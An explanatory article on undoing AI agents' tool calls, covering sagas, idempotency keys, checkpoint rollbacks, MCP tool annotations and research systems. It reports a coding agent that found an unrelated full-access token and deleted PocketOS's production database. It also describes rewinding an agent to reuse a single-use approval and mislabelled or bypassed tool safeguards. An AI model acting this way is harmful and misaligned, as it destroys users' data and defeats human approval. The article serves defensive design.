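| Storage volume deleted at Railway | Cancel the deletion | 48 hours |
| Data changed in a Railway volume | Restore a scheduled backup | 6, 27 or 89 days |
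| Rows changed in Amazon RDS, a managed database | Restore a copy as of a chosen moment | At most 35 days |
| Hotel room booked | Cancel, perhaps for a fee | The hotel's terms |
| Issue opened | Close or delete it | Usually none |
| E-mail sent from Gmail | Cancel it before Gmail sends it | At most 30 seconds |
| Password disclosed | None; replace the password | None |

These periods run whether or not anybody has noticed the damage. If a team has only daily backups at Railway and notices a bad change after eight days, every remaining backup already contains it. Gmail's 30 seconds are a delay before it sends the message.

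Restoring an object doesn't undo a disclosure. Suppose the agent had pasted the database's address, including its password, into issue 318. Dana can remove the text, but notification e-mails and the issue's edit history may still contain it. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which proposes a common way to declare how reversible a tool call is, handles disclosure separately for this reason. Dana should change the password so that the disclosed one no longer works.

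Before an agent uses a tool, it's best to sort the tool's effects by how fully they can be undone. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) divides actions into compensable, partially compensable and non-compensable, and requires explicit authorisation for the last. *Cordon* (2026) similarly separates local changes, which a system can roll back, from messages or issue updates, which it has to delay, audit or compensate for.

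### Sagas

The standard method of compensation comes from databases. In "Sagas" (1987), Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem looked at transactions that run for hours and block other work by locking data. They proposed splitting such a transaction into short ones, T₁ to Tₙ, each of which commits at once. For each step Tᵢ, a programmer also writes a compensating transaction, Cᵢ. The system then guarantees one of two outcomes:

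T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ  or  T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁

If the fourth step fails, the system runs the compensating actions C₃, C₂ and C₁. It doesn't need C₄, because the database rolls back the failed step itself. An agent that calls a remote service can't assume that a failed call was rolled back. A request that times out may have succeeded, so the agent has to check before deciding whether to compensate for it.

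The inverses run in reverse order because the agent's later changes may depend on earlier ones. If an agent creates a project and then moves an issue into it, deleting the project first could delete the issue too.

Compensation doesn't always restore the exact earlier state, and often it shouldn't. For example, an airline's system cancels a reservation by freeing one seat. Restoring the old number of free seats would erase the bookings that other customers have made since.

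An inverse can also fail. If C₂ contains a bug, running it again produces the same error, and the saga can neither finish nor go back. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggested either keeping an alternative version of the code or having a person repair the step, so the system can continue. For an agent, a sensible rule is to retry temporary errors a few times and then give a person a list of the remaining steps. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows the operator failed compensations, missing inverses and leftover costs such as cancellation fees, all marked "unresolved".

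Compensating actions that somebody writes and tests beforehand are safer than ones a model invents after a failure. SagaLLM, a system from 2025, falls between the two because, according to *POLAR* (2026), it generates the compensating actions when it builds the workflow and runs them in reverse order if something fails.

### Reading the old state before the call

Undoing a call often requires information that the call erases. For example, when an agent reassigns an issue to Priya, the server may reply only "Issue updated." Neither the request nor the reply then names the previous assignee.

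*CoAgent* (2026), a system for agents that work on shared resources, requires every tool to have three parts. `prepare` runs immediately before the call and saves what the inverse will need, `exec` makes the change, and `reverse` restores the earlier state. For a command that deletes a database, `prepare` saves the structure and all the rows. For a change to an issue in a tracker, one read request is usually enough. CoAgent deletes the saved data when the agent's session commits, so a user who may want to undo a change after that has to keep a separate copy.

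Somebody else can edit the issue between the read and the write, which makes the saved state out of date. Many web services guard against this with conditional updates. The client sends the version number it read (in HTTP, usually in the `If-Match` header), and the service refuses the update if the version has changed. If a service doesn't support this, the agent process should read the issue as late as possible before the write and check its history afterwards.

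### An issue edited, assigned and announced

Suppose the agent had also worked on issue 290, an earlier request to archive old orders. At 14:06 it replaced the description, reassigned the issue from Omar to Priya, and used an e-mail tool to announce the change to 40 developers. The agent process saved the current state before each call.

| Step | Saved before the call | Inverse | Run it only if |
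|---|---|---|---|
| T₁: replace the description | Old text, version 6 | C₁: put the old text back | The description is still the agent's |
| T₂: assign to Priya | Previous assignee, Omar | C₂: assign to Omar | Priya is still the assignee and hasn't begun work |
| T₃: e-mail 40 developers | Recipients and text | C₃: send a correction | The announcement went out |

At 15:00, Dana starts with C₃, the correction, to explain that the announcement was a mistake and that issue 290 is going back to its earlier state. Sending it first means fewer people act on the wrong information, but it can't reach anyone to whom a developer forwarded the original announcement.

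C₂ then fails because Omar has left the project since 14:06 and the tracker rejects the assignment. Retrying won't help, so Dana assigns the issue to the team's lead instead and notes the difference in the undo record. Since C₁ doesn't depend on C₂, Dana could also have gone on to C₁ and come back to the assignment later.

Before running C₁, Dana compares the current description with the text the agent wrote. They differ because Priya added a paragraph at 14:40. Restoring the old text would delete her paragraph, so Dana merges the two by hand, as with `jobs.py`.

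Undoing the changes may make the tracker send a notification for every edit, and the issue's history now contains both the agent's changes and Dana's. Assigning an issue can also trigger automatic rules, such as one that sets a deadline. The three inverses don't undo changes made by those rules, so Dana should check the history for changes that neither the agent nor a colleague made.

### When a lost reply creates a second issue

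Since the July 2026 revision, a client can no longer resume a broken response stream and collect the reply it missed. Model Context Protocol requires it to send the request again as a new one with a new ID. In another version of the invented session, this produces two issues:

| Time | Agent process | Tracker's server |
|---|---|---|
| 14:05:20.1 | Sends `create_issue`, ID 12 | Starts work |
| 14:05:20.5 | | Creates issue 318 |
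| 14:05:20.6 | Loses the connection | Can't deliver the reply |
| 14:05:22.0 | Sends the call again, ID 13 | Treats it as a new request |
| 14:05:22.4 | Receives "Issue created." | Creates issue 319 |

Under the Model Context Protocol's rules for Streamable HTTP, a closed stream cancels the request. As with stdio, the cancellation can come too late, and here the server had already created the issue. If the connection had broken at 14:05:20.2, the server might have stopped in time. The client can't tell whether it did.

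An idempotency key solves this. An operation is idempotent if running it twice has the same effect as running it once. The agent process creates a random key for the intended action, saves it, and sends the same key with every attempt:

```json
{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":13,"method":"tools/call",
 "params":{"name":"create_issue",
  "arguments":{"project":"shop",
    "title":"New column archived_at in orders",
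    "idempotency_key":"b7e4c1f0-5a92-4d3e-9c61-0f8a2e7d4b15"}}}
```

(The example again omits the metadata.) The server then does the following:

1. It looks for the key among those it has received from the same account.
2. If the key is new, it creates the issue and saves the key, the arguments and the reply.
3. If it finds the key with the same arguments, it returns the saved reply, which names issue 318, and creates nothing.
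4. If it finds the key with different arguments, it refuses the call.

In step 2, the server has to save the key and the issue in one database transaction. Otherwise, a crash after saving only the key would leave a retry to find a key with no issue, and a crash after creating only the issue would cause a retry to create another. The database should also enforce that each key is unique within an account, in case two attempts arrive together. A server that creates issues through another company's API can't use a single transaction, so it has to pass the key to that API, which has to support such keys.

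MCP has no standard field for such a key, so this works only if the tool's author has added one. Some services behind MCP servers accept keys. Stripe, a payment company, returns the saved result when a key is repeated and reports an error if the parameters have changed. It may delete a key after 24 hours, so a later retry could charge the customer again.

If the tracker doesn't support keys, the agent process can search for the issue before retrying. This is easy if the issue's text includes the request's span ID. The process should wait briefly before searching, because the original request may still be running and a new issue may not appear in search results immediately. If both issues already exist, Dana can close 319 as a duplicate and link it to 318.

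### Returning the agent to a checkpoint

A similar duplicate can appear without any network fault. Suppose the agent opens issue 318 and Dana then returns the conversation to a checkpoint from 14:04. The tracker still has the issue, but the agent's context no longer mentions it, so the agent may open another. *Revisable by Design* (2026) makes the general point that a system can always roll back an agent's context but can only partly roll back the outside world.

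*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) tested this with payments. The experiment ran Claude Code with Qwen3-32B and simulated a bank as an MCP server. The bank rejected any transfer whose reference number it had already processed. In each trial, the agent made a transfer and was then restored to a checkpoint from just before it. All 10 trials produced a second payment, compared with none in 10 runs without a restore. The bank's check didn't catch the duplicates because the model wrote a new reference number each time.

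The checkpoint's position made a repeated transfer likely, so the 100% rate doesn't predict how often duplicates happen in ordinary use. But the experiment shows that a model shouldn't generate its own idempotency keys. A malicious payee could also exploit the problem, for example by running a receipt service that crashes the agent after each payment, triggering a restore.

The same paper describes an attack on single-use approvals. An employee gets a manager's permission to delete one customer's data, lets the agent delete it, and then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval. The agent again holds the approval token as if it were unused, and the employee uses it to delete a different customer's data. Both attempts succeeded when the server checked only the token's signature, but the server rejected every attempt when it kept a list of used tokens.

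Moving key generation from the model to the agent process helps, but the process still has to recognise the repeated action. If it derives the key from the session, the tool and the arguments, a reworded title produces a new key. If it numbers the calls instead, one extra call after the restore shifts every later number. Zheng and colleagues propose a program between the agent and its tools that logs irreversible calls and, after a restore, uses a second language model to compare each new call with the log. If a new call means the same thing as a logged one, the program returns the recorded reply without running the call. If the recipient or another important detail differs, the program blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch.

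They haven't implemented this design, and the second model could misjudge a call. Another system, Crab, gives a restored agent cached responses so that it doesn't repeat completed actions, according to *Resume Means Resume* (2026). Until such systems are common, the agent process should keep its list of remote changes outside the checkpoint. After a restore, it can add the list to the conversation and ask Dana before it again calls a tool that made one of those changes.

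### MCP's tool annotations

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can attach four annotations to a tool to describe its effects. MCP's published schema gives each annotation a default, which applies if the server leaves the annotation out. The protocol's list of changes for July 2026 doesn't include any change to these annotations.

| Annotation | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false |
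| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite something, not only add to it | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with outside parties, as a web search does | true |

`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` matter only for tools that aren't read-only. By default, a client should assume that a tool without annotations can delete data, isn't safe to repeat and reaches outside systems.

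None of MCP's four tool hints shows whether someone can undo a call. A tool that e-mails 40 people only adds something, so its author can correctly set `destructiveHint` to false, although nobody can recall the messages. Deleting a Railway volume is destructive, but the user can now cancel the deletion within 48 hours.

The server supplies these labels itself, so under the MCP specification, clients should not trust them unless they come from a trusted server, as *Can You Undo It?* points out. The labels are useful for deciding when to ask the user, but a malicious server can label a deletion as read-only.

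OpenAI says Codex's approval rule for destructive tools applies to tools annotated as destructive, even if they are also marked read-only. That wording leaves unclear whether Codex also treats a tool as destructive by default when the annotation is missing, so it's worth testing with a harmless tool. If the user has set `approvals_reviewer = "auto_review"`, eligible requests go to a reviewer agent instead of a person, so approval records should include who or what gave the approval.

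The July revision's list of adopted proposals includes no undo operation or idempotency key. The revision does make it easier for a server to ask the user a question during a call. In the Model Context Protocol's release post, Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase says the company's tools can use this to ask for confirmation before running a query that would delete data. When a deletion can't be reversed, asking first is more useful than trying to compensate for it afterward.

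### Research on undo for agents

Few agent systems include an undo mechanism. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over time, found a rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works, or about 6%.

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed an early design in *GoEX*, a runtime that keeps a table pairing API calls with their inverses. They argued that people judge an action's result more easily than a proposed action, provided they can reverse it afterwards. If a call isn't in the table, a language model writes an inverse, and the system records whether it worked. They accepted that the model may get the inverse of each call wrong once. That may be tolerable for a chat message but not for the only copy of a database, so developers can also fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to calls with a known inverse.

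For databases, GoEX either runs a reverse operation or holds the transaction open until the user decides whether to keep the change. It can first test a reverse operation on a small imitation of the database that the model generates. For actions such as sending e-mail, it limits the damage by giving the agent only the credentials the task needs. The current version chooses the credentials by looking for the service's name in the user's prompt, which is easy to fool. Patil and colleagues report no measurements.

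Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built undo into a group of agents that repair faults in cloud systems. One agent makes changes in batches of at most 20 commands and puts each change on a stack together with the earlier state. After each batch, STRATUS calculates a severity score from the number of alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines, each with a weight:

μ = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines

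If the score is higher than before the batch, a separate undo agent works back through the stack. In the paper's example of a faulty software update, the score rises from 15 to 30 and the undo returns it to 15. In another example, moving work off a machine raises the score from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, so STRATUS keeps the change. The system either refuses commands that have no inverse or replaces them with recoverable ones. For instance, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

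STRATUS solved at least 1.5 times as many repair problems as earlier agents on two benchmarks, but undo is only one part of the system, so this result doesn't show how much undo contributed. If a command deletes customer records and no alert covers them, the score μ doesn't rise and STRATUS doesn't undo the deletion. Chen and colleagues assume that only one agent writes at a time, and they acknowledge that undo is harder for application data and effects outside the cloud system.

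Atomix combines compensation with delay. It runs a reversible call at once and compensates for it if a later step fails. It holds back an irreversible call, such as an e-mail, until the whole group of actions is ready to commit. Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 e-mails that belonged to failed or abandoned work, so that none of them should have gone out:

| Method | E-mails sent by mistake |
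|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Sagas | 400 |
| Replaying from a checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the e-mail tool wrongly labelled | 300 |

Sagas do badly here because they act only after the e-mail has been sent. Atomix's zero out of 500 is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.74%, at 95% confidence. Two older methods also scored zero, but they needed 30 and 50 lines of code per tool, against 17 for Atomix. The last row shows how much the results depend on correct labels.

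The result for recovery is weaker. In a shopping-service benchmark where each call had a 30% chance of an injected fault, Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving errors behind. Replaying from a checkpoint did about as well, completing 16, while the other methods completed at most two. Atomix protects only calls that go through its adapters, so a `curl` command in the shell could bypass it.

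When an e-mail is held back, the request record needs a second entry for when it is sent or cancelled. The agent receives a message that the e-mail is in a queue, and may log this as a success minutes before the e-mail is sent. If the group of actions fails, the e-mail is never sent.

### PocketOS: a deleted database

According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database on 24 April 2026. PocketOS is a small company that provides reservation and payment software to car-rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. Jer Crane, the company's founder, and Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, each published an account.

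Abdelwahab reproduces the request in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent used `curl` to send a `volumeDelete` operation to Railway's API with the ID of a storage volume. It had been working on an unrelated problem and found an access token in a file on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the account.

Because the agent used `curl`, a trace of its shell could have recorded this request, including the token if the trace kept long strings. But the request identified the volume only by its ID, and nothing in it showed that the volume held a production database. The agent also wrote an explanation, which Crane published in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since a model can write a plausible account of any mistake. Neither the request nor the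 explanation could help restore the data.

Railway's dashboard let users cancel a volume deletion for 48 hours, but the API deleted the volume immediately and permanently. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's forum, an employee explained this difference to another customer who had lost a volume on 13 April.

The two accounts differ on whether the deletion removed the backups. Crane wrote that the deletion took nine seconds and removed the backups too, because Railway stored them in the same volume. The latest backup he could find elsewhere was three months old, and after more than 30 hours Railway still hadn't told him whether it could recover the data. Abdelwahab says that the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" in Railway's interface, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies of customers' data in case of disaster.

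Railway recovered the database, and Abdelwahab says the customer is running again with all its data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports the recovery. Abdelwahab doesn't say whether the data came from the customer's own backups, an off-site copy or something else, so other customers can't tell how recent a recovered copy would be or whether Railway could do the same for them.

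A compensating action would have been useless here, because a new volume would be empty. PocketOS needed a recent copy that the agent's token couldn't delete, for example in an account with another provider. Anyone in the same position should contact the provider at once with the volume's ID and the time it was deleted, and stop the agent before it attempts a repair.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and now also delays the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's own MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and lets users choose which projects an agent can reach. An agent with a shell can still find an old token on disk and call the API directly, as this one did, so he overstates the protection when he claims that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.
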